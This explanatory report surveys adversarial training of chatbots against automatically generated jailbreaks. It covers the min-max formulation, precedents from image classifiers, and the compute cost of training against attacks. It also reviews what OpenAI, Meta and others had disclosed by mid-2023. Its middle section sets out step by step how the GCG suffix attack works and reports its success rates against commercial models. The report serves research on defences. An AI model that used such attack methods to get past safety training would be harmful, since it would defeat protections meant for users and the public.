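# Adversarial training against automatically generated jailbreaks: cost, robustness and public disclosure

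## Adversarial training and jailbreaks before July 2023

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model robust against hostile inputs. Developers attack the model, train it to respond correctly to the attacks that succeeded, and repeat the process. The method was developed mainly for image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures. In 2023 it became a candidate defence for chatbots, which some users had learned to manipulate into answering requests that the chatbots should refuse.

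A chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues noted in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) that a model trained only on internet text follows instructions poorly and reproduces the bias and profanity in that text. Providers, the companies that train language models and offer them to the public, therefore add safety training, a shorter round of further training (fine-tuning) that teaches the model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Safety training usually includes examples of instructions with good answers. It often also includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's outputs and the training rewards the kind they prefer.

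A refusal is the short apology that a safety-trained model gives in place of an answer. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model comply anyway. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand. For instance, users told ChatGPT that they were studying the harms of language models and needed samples of what a model should never say. Prompt injection is a related attack that targets an honest user. A third party hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for that user.

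Red-teaming is the same search for failures, done deliberately by or for the developer. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 attacks from such an exercise at Anthropic. Their larger RLHF models, with up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, set by training), were harder to red-team than the smaller ones, while three other kinds of model showed no trend with size.

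Robustness to jailbreaks is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of a fixed list of harmful requests for which an attack obtains compliance. The rate depends on who or what judges the replies. Carlini and colleagues searched each reply for a target word, so a reply that opened with an insult and then took it back as a joke still counted as a success. The rate also needs to be compared with how often the model complies when there is no attack. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) sent harmful requests, without an attack, to two public chatbots built on Meta's LLaMA model. Vicuna complied with 5% of them and Alpaca with 95%, so a 96% success rate against Alpaca is not evidence of a strong attack.

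### The min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses. For an image classifier the goal is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an image drawn from the data 𝒟, and y for its correct label. The loss L increases as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker changes the pixels by δ, chosen from a set 𝒮 of allowed changes, typically those too small for a person to notice.

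The formula's inner problem is to attack the current model by finding the permitted change to an image that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to train the model by adjusting its weights to reduce the loss on these worst-case images. Training repeats this inner attack as the weights change, and it may differ from the attack someone later uses on the finished model.

Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent as their inner attack. It starts from a random point within the permitted range and computes the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. It moves each pixel a small step in that direction, pulls back any pixel that has left the range, and repeats. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, each colour value could change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the attack took seven steps of size 2. An ordinary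 training step then used the altered image in place of the original.

It is not obvious that this solves the min-max problem. Danskin's theorem implies that, for smooth functions, a gradient descent step computed at the worst-case input also lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and the inner attack finds only an approximate maximum, so the support is mostly experimental. The worst-case loss fell steadily during training, and 100,000 random restarts of the attack on a single image ended at very similar losses, without outliers. A short search from one starting point seemed to do about as well as a long one.

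The formula is attractive because it aims to defend against a whole class of attacks. If the loss is small for every change in 𝒮, no change in 𝒮 fools the model, whichever algorithm produced it. Patching, which responds to attacks after they appear, offers no comparable guarantee. But the guarantee covers only changes in 𝒮, and it holds only if the inner attack finds a loss close to the true maximum.

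The same structure carries over to a chatbot:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{harm}}}\Big[\max_{s\in\mathcal{S}} -\log p_\theta(r \mid x\oplus s)\Big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(u,v)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{help}}}\big[-\log p_\theta(v \mid u)\big]$$

Now x is a harmful request and s is a string of tokens that the attacker adds to it, for example as a suffix. The target r is a refusal, and p is the probability that the model gives it, so the first term is large when the attack has made refusal unlikely. In the second term, u is a harmless request, v is a good answer to it, and λ sets the weight given to ordinary helpfulness. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (July 2023), which introduced the automatic attack GCG, describes this procedure in words as attacking the model, training it on the correct response, and probably training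 it on harmless queries as well.

Harmless prompts are hard to leave out of the training data. Jain and colleagues report that a model fine-tuned only on harmful prompts with refusals quickly comes to refuse everything. This is the extreme case of over-refusal, a common side effect of safety training. Mądry and colleagues had earlier found a similar failure in image classifiers, where small networks trained against a strong attack assigned every image to the same class.

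The inner problem is harder for text than for images in two respects. First, pixels vary almost continuously, so a gradient shows which way to change them, but tokens are discrete, and a vocabulary of V tokens yields Vⁿ strings of length n. Second, 𝒮 has no natural boundary for text. An altered image has to look unaltered, but nobody checks a chatbot prompt by eye, and as Jain and colleagues observe, little except the maximum input length limits the attacker.

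Attackers also tend to search for something slightly different from what the formula describes. Carlini and colleagues tried to make one particular harmful opening likely, rather than to make a refusal unlikely, because a model that begins a reply harmfully tends to continue that way. Checking a short opening takes a single forward pass (one run of the model over an input), whereas judging a full reply takes a pass for every token. With such an inner attack, the attacker's and trainer's objectives are not exact opposites, so the min-max formula is an idealisation and the argument from Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply.

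### Why image developers could afford it, and why few seem to have used it

Running an attack of N gradient steps within each training step slows training by a factor of roughly N. For images, N is usually small. Jain and colleagues say that one to five gradient computations are enough for an attack, and that even strong training schemes use fewer than ten per training step. Mądry and colleagues, however, used 40 steps on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

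Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, judged the standard method too slow to be practical for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They proposed generating the attacks with almost no extra computation by reusing the gradients that training already computes to update the weights. Their version ran 7 to 30 times faster than other strong methods and produced an ImageNet model with 40% accuracy under attack after two days on four graphics processors. *Fast is better than free* (2020) points out that the technique still needed more than ten hours to train a robust CIFAR-10 model and two days for ImageNet, whereas ordinary training took minutes and hours respectively.

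The heavy computing that adversarial training required was an easier problem to address than its effect on accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of clean images correctly after normal training, but 87.3% after adversarial training. Under a 20-step attack, the adversarially trained network still classified only 45.8% of images correctly.

The protection was also narrow. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply once the attacker could change pixels slightly more than the training attack had. Networks trained against large one-step changes memorised the pattern of that attack and had no resistance to a multi-step one. An adaptive attack, which is designed to beat a particular defence, can fall outside 𝒮 altogether. Jain and colleagues give the example of an attacker who changes what a picture shows instead of adding faint noise to it.

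Adversarial training seems to have remained mostly a research method, though it is hard to establish how many commercial image systems used it. Companies could protect their models more cheaply by keeping the weights secret, so that attackers saw only a model's outputs (black-box access) and not its weights and gradients (white-box access). Jain and colleagues write that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID owe much of their security to this secrecy. Tests on CIFAR-10 also suggest that secrecy helps. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept at least 64% accuracy against attacks built on a separately trained copy, compared with 45.8% against white-box attacks.

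### Two precedents in language

Before 2023, researchers had tried both halves of the min-max loop on language models, though not together on a chatbot. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the attack in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Their target was a DeepMind chatbot based on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, which had been given a hand-written prompt but no safety fine-tuning. A second copy of Gopher wrote questions, the chatbot answered them, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model classified each answer as offensive or not.

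The question-writer produced half a million questions from a one-line prompt asking for a list of them. The classifier flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's answers, or 3.7%, as offensive. The researchers then trained the question-writer by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each offensive answer it drew, which raised the rate above 40%. At that setting, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", and most of these were variants on what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, the questions were about as varied and difficult as those written by paid human adversaries.

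The first of those settings would have been a poor inner attack, since a target trained against it would mainly have learned to handle questions about invisibility. Perez and colleagues did not test this; they proposed training the attacker and target jointly but left the chatbot unchanged. They also restricted themselves to well-formed questions that a user might ask, excluding the gibberish that gradient-based searches produce.

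Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied adversarial training on a deliberately modest task in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). A language model added one sentence to short passages of fan fiction, and a classifier with 304 million parameters had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. A failure was a continuation with an injury that the classifier accepted.

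After a first round of training on 166,210 labelled passages, the team attacked the classifier in three ways and retrained it after each:

- Contractors wrote passages by hand that described an injury but that the classifier scored as safe, which gave 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, paraphrased the successful ones, and the team kept the paraphrases that still got past the classifier (12,514 examples).
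- Contractors worked with a tool that highlighted the most influential tokens and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score (4,904 examples).

The main measure was the time a contractor needed to find a new failure. With the tool, this rose from 13 minutes against the original classifier to 26 against the final one, and without the tool it rose from 20 to 44. The remaining failures were generally milder, with injuries more often implied than described. Ordinary performance did not suffer. In a fresh set of about 100,000 passages, every version of the classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 that contained an injury.

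This trade-off is better than the one on CIFAR-10, and the set-up explains at least part of the difference. Adversarial examples made up only about 11% of the final training set, whereas Mądry and colleagues attacked every image. The classifier also ran at a very strict threshold, at which every version, including the original, rejected about a quarter of harmless passages. A story generator can write another sentence when one is rejected, but a chatbot that turned away a quarter of harmless requests would be close to useless.

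The doubling is also specific to these attackers. Members of the research team, using the same tool with different tricks, constructed more blatant failures than the contractors had. The attacks relied on human ingenuity throughout because an attempt to fine-tune a language model as the adversary had not worked. Each failure took at least 13 minutes of paid labour to find, so the loop could not run at every training step as it does for images.

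### Text attacks too weak to measure with

A fully automatic inner attack on a safety-trained chatbot would have filled that gap. In June 2023 Carlini and colleagues examined the best candidates, ARCA and GBDA, which both use gradients to guide a search over tokens. The attacker could insert 30 tokens into a harmless conversation and had to make the model produce a given toxic phrase. With the tokens placed after the user's question, ARCA succeeded in 84% of cases against GPT-2, an old model with no chat or safety training, and in 61% against LLaMA. Against Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, ARCA succeeded in 8% of cases and GBDA in 1%.

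The results could mean that fine-tuning had made Vicuna robust or that the attacks were weak. To find out which, the researchers built puzzles with known solutions. They took text whose next token is nearly always the same, as "Obama" follows "Barack". They then searched by brute force for preceding tokens that make the model continue with something else, an outcome with a probability of about one in a million. ARCA solved 11.1% of the puzzles and GBDA solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%.

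Brute force takes a lot of computation, so these tests used only GPT-2, and the targets were rare tokens, not harmful ones. They prove that the attacks were weak, but not that Vicuna could be broken. Evidence that it could came from chatbots that accept images. Carlini and colleagues ran projected gradient descent on the pixels of an input image, for at most 500 steps, and every attempt produced toxic output on every model they tried. One of these models, Mini GPT-4, contained Vicuna with its weights frozen. Inputs that defeat the fine-tuning therefore existed, at least in the continuous form that an image takes inside the model, and the text searches might have failed to find their equivalents in words.

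If the attack used to generate examples for adversarial training misses most of the known failures, the model learns little from training against it, and a low success rate for the same attack afterwards would not show that the model is robust. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search over text could produce harmful output from safety-trained models without any image, and GCG appeared the following month.

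## The automatic attack of July 2023 and the cost of training against it

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) was the better text search that Carlini and colleagues had conjectured. Andy Zou and five co-authors, including Carlini, published it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG takes a request that a safety-trained model would refuse and searches for a suffix, usually near-gibberish, that makes the model comply. The search needs the model's weights, which a provider has for its own models, so a provider could use GCG to generate attacks during adversarial training. The obstacle was the amount of computing each attack took.

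### How GCG finds a suffix

Like Carlini and colleagues, Zou and colleagues targeted the opening of the model's reply, in this case a few words of agreement that repeat the request. They rejected targeting a particular harmful text because a request usually has many possible answers, and a text that answers one request is no use for another. Targeting only the first word would be simpler, but the search might then find a suffix that makes the model drop the harmful request and agree to something harmless.

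Let x be the request, s the suffix and t₁, …, t_H the tokens of the agreeing opening. GCG looks for the suffix that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(s) \;=\; -\log p_\theta(t \mid x\oplus s) \;=\; -\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p_\theta\big(t_i \mid x\oplus s\oplus t_1\cdots t_{i-1}\big)$$

This loss is zero if the model is certain to begin its reply with the opening, and large if it is almost certain not to. Scoring a single suffix takes only one forward pass, but there are far too many suffixes to score them all. In the published runs the suffix had 20 tokens, and each step of the search went as follows:

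1. Compute the gradient of the loss at each of the 20 positions. The gradient has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, which estimates how the loss would change if that token took the position.
2. For each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the largest estimated fall in the loss. This leaves 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Pick 512 of these swaps at random and run the model on each resulting suffix to get its exact loss.
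4. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss and begin the next step from it.

The search ran for 500 steps. It needed both the gradient and the exact check, because the gradient's estimate is often wrong when tokens are discrete. Checking every swap exactly would be reliable but far too slow, since a 20-token suffix has about 640,000 possible single swaps with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

Most of GCG's method was already in use. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, also uses gradients to shortlist swaps and then checks them exactly, but it chooses one position in advance and tests swaps only there. GCG spreads the same number of checks over all positions. Zou and colleagues describe the change as seemingly minor and its effect as surprisingly large.

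### What the attack achieved

"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" tested GCG on two open 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Meta's Llama-2-Chat. When GCG searched for a separate suffix for each of 100 harmful requests, Vicuna complied with 99% of them and Llama-2-Chat with 56%. A second search looked for a single suffix that would work on 25 requests at once, by adding up their losses. On 100 other requests not used in the search, this suffix succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 84% on Llama-2-Chat.

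AutoPrompt did equally well on Vicuna in that second test but reached only 35% on Llama-2-Chat, so the quality of the search mattered most against the harder target. This is relevant to adversarial training because the target is supposed to get harder as training goes on. The gap was wider still on a stricter test, in which the model had to output a given harmful string exactly. GCG succeeded with 88% of strings on Vicuna and 57% on Llama-2-Chat, while AutoPrompt succeeded with 25% and 3%. GBDA, one of the two attacks that Carlini and colleagues had shown to be weak, never succeeded.

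Two of these results suggest that GCG is still an imperfect inner attack. On Llama-2-Chat, the shared suffix worked on 84% of new requests, but a separate search for each request succeeded on only 56%. Each search could in principle have found the shared suffix, so many of them must have missed an attack that existed. The two tests used different requests, so the comparison is loose. Still, Mądry and colleagues got nearly identical losses from repeated attacks on one image, and there is no comparable evidence for GCG.

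The paper drew attention because its attack transferred to commercial chatbots, whose weights Zou and colleagues could not see. They optimised two suffixes on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, and a third on those models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot. They then sent 388 harmful requests to models from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), Anthropic (Claude Instant 1 and Claude 2) and Google (PaLM-2). The table gives the attack success rate in per cent.

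| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request with an instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Suffix from Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Success with at least one of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

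The fourth suffix in the last row is the other three joined together. The columns are not fully comparable, because PaLM-2's answers varied from run to run, so Zou and colleagues checked eight and counted a success if any one complied. The high figure for GPT-3.5 may also be partly due to Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's responses, since attacks on image models transfer unusually well between a model and others trained to imitate it.

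Although the attack succeeded against Claude 2 only 2.1% of the time, one of the paper's examples got past the model by first playing a word game that replaced key terms in the request. On GPT-3.5, one of the authors spent up to 30 seconds rewording each failed request and raised the success rate to nearly 100%. An attacker can therefore combine the automatic search with a little human effort, and adversarial training on GCG's raw output alone does not include such attacks.

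### Eighty-five thousand to one

The attack's settings determine how much compute it needs. Each step computes one gradient and scores 512 candidates, which makes 513 forward passes if the gradient counts as one. Over 500 steps, each suffix takes 500 × 513 = 256,500 passes. Running the search on two models doubles this to 513,000, the figure Jain and colleagues give for the attack.

Training on the finished attack is trivial by comparison. A training step runs the model forward over the example and then backward to compute how the weights should change. A common rule of thumb puts the backward run at about twice the cost of the forward one, so the whole step costs about three forward passes. On that assumption,

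$$\frac{500 \times 513}{3} \;=\; 85{,}500$$

Finding one attack therefore takes roughly 85,000 times as much compute as training on it. The ratio is about 7 for the seven-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, where each step takes about as much compute as a training step. Jain and colleagues put the compute gap between GCG and attacks in computer vision at five to six orders of magnitude. That is about right for image attacks that need only one gradient, but the gap between GCG and the seven-step attack is closer to four orders.

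The ratio depends most on the assumption that the search runs for all 500 steps, but a developer can stop as soon as an attack succeeds. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, trained models never to output the word "purple", an artificial rule that makes failures easy to recognise. Before this training, GCG needed only 50 to 100 steps to find a working suffix. At 100 steps and the same batch of 512, the ratio would fall to about 17,000.

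The saving tends to disappear as the defence improves. For a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, Kim and colleagues needed 100 steps and a 20-token suffix at first, 500 steps and 100 tokens after fine-tuning against "purple", and 2,300 steps and 300 tokens after adversarial training. With the batch unchanged, 2,300 steps would put the ratio near 390,000, not counting the longer suffix, which makes every pass slower. On Vicuna, however, the number of steps rose from 50 to 1,000 and then fell to 500.

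The calculation also treats every pass as having the same length and using the same amount of compute. This is reasonable if the model learns to give a short refusal, which is about as long as the opening that GCG targets. But the 512 candidates all begin with the same request, and software can reuse the model's intermediate results for that part, so the search may take somewhat less compute than calculated.

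Finally, the ratio applies to an attack on one request that the trainer uses once. Training on the same attack several times reduces the computation per example. A suffix that works on many requests can do the same, but it takes more computation to find because the search has to score each candidate on every request. With 25 requests and two models, the search could take close to 13 million passes. The average also depends on how many training examples need an attack. If one in ten carries a fresh suffix, the average computation per example is about 8,500 times the normal amount, rather than 85,000.

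### From passes to hours

The measured times vary widely because the researchers ran different searches on different hardware. *HarmBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), reports 20 minutes for one GCG attack on a 7-billion-parameter model using a single A100, an Nvidia data-centre graphics processor. Kim and colleagues report an average of 12 hours per suffix, also on one A100. Most of their suffixes were much longer than 20 tokens, they optimised each one over ten prompts, and some searches ran for 3,000 steps.

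*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports that running ten steps of GCG on each of 200 harmful requests takes 3 to 10 hours on one Nvidia L40S, depending on model size. That is about 5 to 18 seconds per step. At that rate, one 500-step attack would take between 45 minutes and two and a half hours, although the settings may not match those of the original paper.

PAIR, an automatic attack in which one chatbot writes and revises jailbreaks aimed at another, takes 34 seconds and costs about three cents on average, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024). GCG generally takes much longer and needs specialised hardware. However, PAIR's prompts are readable, unlike GCG's, so a model trained only against PAIR would learn from a different kind of attack.

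Fine-tuning itself can take very little compute. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to avoid the word "purple", and each run took less than one hour on an A100, partly because they adjusted only a small set of added weights. A single attack on the fine-tuned model took about twelve times as long as the training.

Suppose a developer makes 500 updates to a 7-billion-parameter model and generates eight new attacks for each. At 20 minutes per attack, the 4,000 attacks would take about 1,330 A100-hours, or nearly seven days on eight A100s working in parallel. The developer cannot prepare the attacks in advance, because each batch has to target the model as it stands after the previous update. Mazeika and colleagues used the same numbers of updates and attacks for R2D2, their adversarial training method, but they continued old attacks for a few steps instead of starting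 new ones, and finished in 16 hours on eight A100s.

Four thousand examples is also a small number. Ganguli and colleagues released 38,961 human-written attacks, and generating that many with GCG would take about 13,000 A100-hours. Jain and colleagues wanted to test adversarial training in 2023 but judged it computationally infeasible to train on attacks made by an optimiser, so they drew on that human-written collection instead.

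At an assumed price of $2 per A100-hour, 1,330 hours comes to less than $3,000. How much computing the attacks would add to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, depends on the model. If each pass through the model covers about 100 tokens, the 4,000 attacks process about 100 billion tokens. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models learned from 18 trillion tokens, and each token took three passes' worth of computing, so the attacks would add about 0.2% to the computing used to pretrain one of them. For Pythia, an older research family trained on about 300 billion tokens, the figure would be about 11%. The cost was a serious obstacle for a university group. A large provider could have paid for a modest run, but not for a fresh GCG attack on every example in a large training set.

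### How the cost grows with the model

The computation needed for a forward pass grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If the number of steps stays the same, an attack on a 70-billion-parameter model takes ten times as long as one on a 7-billion-parameter model, or about 3 hours and 20 minutes of A100 time. The 4,000 attacks in the example would take about 13,300 A100-hours. The real figure would probably be higher, because the model would have to be split across several processors, which adds overhead. At the usual two bytes per parameter, its weights fill 140 gigabytes, more than one A100 can hold.

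The number of steps may also change with model size. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked Pythia models with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion. Most of their targets were classifiers built from these models, for example to recognise spam. Larger Pythia models took more steps to break, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took similar numbers of steps. Attacking the larger models in both families always took more arithmetic operations.

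They also trained classifiers against GCG, adding 200 new attacks in each round. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more compute that the total was higher. The number of attacks may still be manageable. On several tasks, five rounds, or about 1,000 new attacks, cut the success rate from above 90% to below 20%. At 20 minutes each, 1,000 attacks on a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 330 A100-hours. But a chatbot has to refuse many kinds of request while still answering harmless ones, so it may well need more examples than a spam filter.

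Running the attacks for adversarial training, like pretraining, takes compute in proportion to the model's number of parameters. If the number of attacks and the amount of pretraining text stay fixed, the attacks take the same share of total compute at every model size. Developers usually train larger models on more text, which makes that share smaller.

### Doubts from computer vision

Zou and colleagues did not test adversarial training. They ended their paper with questions about it:

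- Would repeated rounds of attack and training eventually produce a model that resists GCG, and would it also resist slight modifications, such as a search with more steps?
- Could such a model keep its general abilities, as adversarially trained models in older fields of machine learning had not?
- Might a larger amount of ordinary safety training already solve part of the problem?
- Could developers prevent the behaviour during pretraining instead?

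"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" describes adversarial training as the most effective method known from experiments for making models robust, but gives a pessimistic view of the general approach. Its introduction says that the best defences against altered images are almost never used in practice, because they take too much computing, reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs and usually stop only a narrowly defined class of attack. The paper presents this history as a reason to look for thorough alternatives to repairing a model after it has learned to produce harmful content.

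The analogy with images is strongest on computing, since adversarial training takes much more of it for text. In July 2023 it was unclear whether the analogy also held for accuracy. Adversarial training had made image classifiers less accurate but not Redwood Research's injury classifier, and none of these was a chatbot. The objection that training protects only against a narrow set of attacks may be more serious for text, because there is no natural limit on how much an attacker can change it. A model trained against 20-token suffixes could face a longer suffix, a reworded request or a conversation spread over several turns.

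Text does have one advantage over images for the trainer, which Zou and colleagues mention in another context. No suffix makes it right to answer a harmful request, so the trainer can allow the attacker any suffix and still know that the correct response is to refuse. With images, a large enough change to a picture of a cat can turn it into a picture of something else, which changes the correct label.

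Zou and colleagues acknowledged that the transfer results were some evidence against the pessimistic view. Newer models resisted better, with the attack succeeding less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 and hardly ever on Claude 2, so ordinary safety training might have been working. But the suffixes had been optimised on Vicuna, which was trained to imitate ChatGPT, and that could also explain much of the difference. To separate the two explanations, they proposed training similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4 and optimising suffixes on those. If the success rates rose, the apparent robustness would have come from the attacker's choice of model.

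GCG takes a lot of computation for attackers too, so Jain and colleagues proposed describing an attacker by the number of model evaluations it can run, and counting a defence as useful if it substantially raises the number an attack needs. The trainer still needs more computation, since it must find new attacks after every update, whereas an attacker can use one suffix on hundreds of requests. Jain and colleagues considered large-scale adversarial training unappealing given the computation it required in 2023. They noted that a much faster text attack would make such training practical, but would also help attackers get past simple defences, such as filters for gibberish, that held up in their tests largely because the available searches were too weak to defeat them.

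## What providers had disclosed by mid-2023

A provider might already have known the answers to some of Zou and colleagues' questions about adversarial training, since it had its own models' weights and could afford a modest training run. But in what they published up to August 2023, the companies did not report running a gradient-based attack on a chatbot during its training. This covers OpenAI's documents on ChatGPT and GPT-4, Meta's account of safety training for Llama 2, Anthropic's announcement of Claude 2, and press statements about GCG from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The closest report was a March 2023 magazine article, which said that OpenAI was setting chatbots to attack ChatGPT and training it on the attacks that worked.

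### Four things a provider might disclose

The word "adversarial" is a poor guide to what a provider has done. In OpenAI's documents on GPT-4, adversarial testing means that experts tried to make the model misbehave. Mazeika and colleagues describe Llama 2 Chat as adversarially trained because Meta used several rounds of manual red-teaming. It is more useful to ask who or what produced the attacks, and whether the model then trained on them. A provider might disclose that it does any of the following:

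- runs a gradient-based attack such as GCG on the model during training
- has another language model write attacks, and adds the successful ones to the training data
- adds jailbreaks written by people to the training data
- hardens its models in some way that it does not describe

A gradient-based attack comes closest to the worst-case search in the min-max formula, and it can find gibberish that nobody would think to type. A language model can also attack each new version of its target, with far less computation. But it mostly writes readable text and may repeat one trick, as Perez and colleagues' question-writing model did when it kept producing questions about invisibility.

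Human attackers are inventive but slow. Training on their attacks is still adversarial training if they attack each new version of the model, as Redwood Research's contractors did, whereas training on a collection of old jailbreaks is patching. If a provider doesn't describe how it hardened a chatbot, it could have used either of these methods, or just added a filter that leaves the model itself unchanged.

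### Attacks written by people

OpenAI had disclosed that it trained on human-written jailbreaks. Jan Leike, who led its alignment team, told MIT Technology Review that everybody at the company had tried to break ChatGPT before its launch in November 2022, and that outside groups had done the same (Heaven, 2023, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*).

After the launch, users found many more ways to break it. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said the company adds the jailbreaks it finds to its training and testing data. She gave no numbers and did not say whether OpenAI tests on jailbreaks it has not trained on. If it does not, a good test result could mean only that the model has memorised the known ones.

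OpenAI gave more detail in the documents it published with GPT-4 later in March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk tried to make the model misbehave, and OpenAI used data from them in training. For example, it collected extra data to teach GPT-4 to refuse requests for ways to make dangerous chemicals. The *GPT-4 System Card*, a companion document on safety, reports that the people who label OpenAI's training data also tried to get round the model's intended behaviour and ranked its replies from best to worst. OpenAI says that training on these rankings made the model more robust but did not fully solve the problem of jailbreaks.

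Neither document states how many attacks there were or how much they helped. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, but that figure reflects all of the safety measures together and does not separate jailbreaks from plain requests. Some of the system card's wording may have been written after March 2023, because the current version mentions DALL-E 3, an image generator that OpenAI released later that year.

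The GPT-4 system card is most detailed about how OpenAI used harmful prompts once it had them. GPT-4 replied to each prompt, and a second copy of GPT-4 used a list of human-written rules to classify the reply, for instance as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, a harmful answer or a safe one. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones. To make the harmless requests difficult, it had its models change harmful prompts just enough that they no longer asked for anything disallowed.

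This procedure addresses much of the outer problem in the chatbot version of the min-max formula, since it trains the model to refuse harmful requests and keep answering harmless ones. It does not address the inner problem of finding the prompts that GPT-4 handled worst, and the system card describes no automatic search for them. Its prompts came mostly from ordinary users, with their consent, and the rest came from red-teamers, a model and existing collections.

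Meta also relied on collected attacks. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company first gathered adversarial prompts, paired them with safe answers and included them in fine-tuning. It then trained a safety reward model (a model that scores replies for safety) and gathered more challenging prompts for reinforcement learning. Finally, Meta put an instruction to be safe and responsible before each prompt and trained the model to give the resulting, safer answer without the instruction. Gathering harder prompts as training goes on resembles adversarial training, which alternates between attacking the model and training it. But Mazeika and colleagues describe Meta's red-teaming as manual, so people rather than an algorithm wrote the attacks.

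The GCG paper, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, also says that most safety training was aimed at "natural" attacks, in which people try to trick the model by hand. This description covered open models and what companies had disclosed about closed ones. The researchers thought the approach made sense because most attackers were people, but they suspected that automated attacks would make many existing protections inadequate. Two of the six authors worked at Google DeepMind, but their description of closed models covers only what companies had disclosed, so it is not evidence about unpublished work at Google.

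### Chatbots set to attack ChatGPT

The only specific report of automated attacks is in the MIT Technology Review article. Heaven wrote that OpenAI's researchers were using adversarial training to stop users from jailbreaking ChatGPT. One chatbot generated text intended to make another break its rules, and successful attacks went into ChatGPT's training data in the hope that it would learn to ignore them. This description fits attacks written by another language model, and nothing in it suggests a gradient-based search.

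The passage is Heaven's own narration, with no source given. He had interviewed Leike, Agarwal and two other OpenAI researchers, John Schulman and Liam Fedus, so the information probably came from one or more of them. But none of them describes the method in the published interview. Agarwal spoke of adding jailbreaks OpenAI had found, without mentioning a chatbot that wrote them. Leike said he was very optimistic that "some targeted adversarial training" could improve the situation a lot, though he was not sure the problem would ever go away entirely. His wording fits a method OpenAI was still trying out at least as well as one it already relied on.

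Heaven gives no figures and few details. Several of the missing facts would affect how much protection to expect:

- Did OpenAI train the attacking chatbot to find jailbreaks, or only prompt it to try? Training made Perez and colleagues' attacker more successful but also more repetitive.
- Did the attacker face each new version of ChatGPT, or did OpenAI generate one batch of attacks and reuse it?
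- How many attacks did OpenAI add, and who or what decided that an attack had succeeded?
- Had OpenAI used the method in any of the updates to ChatGPT since November, and did jailbreaking become harder as a result?

The article's only evidence on results is Agarwal's comment that it was still quite easy to write prompts that stopped ChatGPT from refusing. GCG's later success against GPT-3.5 is also weak evidence about OpenAI's method. Zou and colleagues tested version 0301, labelled for 1 March 2023, two days before the article, so it would not reflect any later training. Their suffixes were also mostly gibberish, while a chatbot told to write jailbreaks would probably produce ordinary sentences, so OpenAI's method could have worked against readable attacks without stopping GCG.

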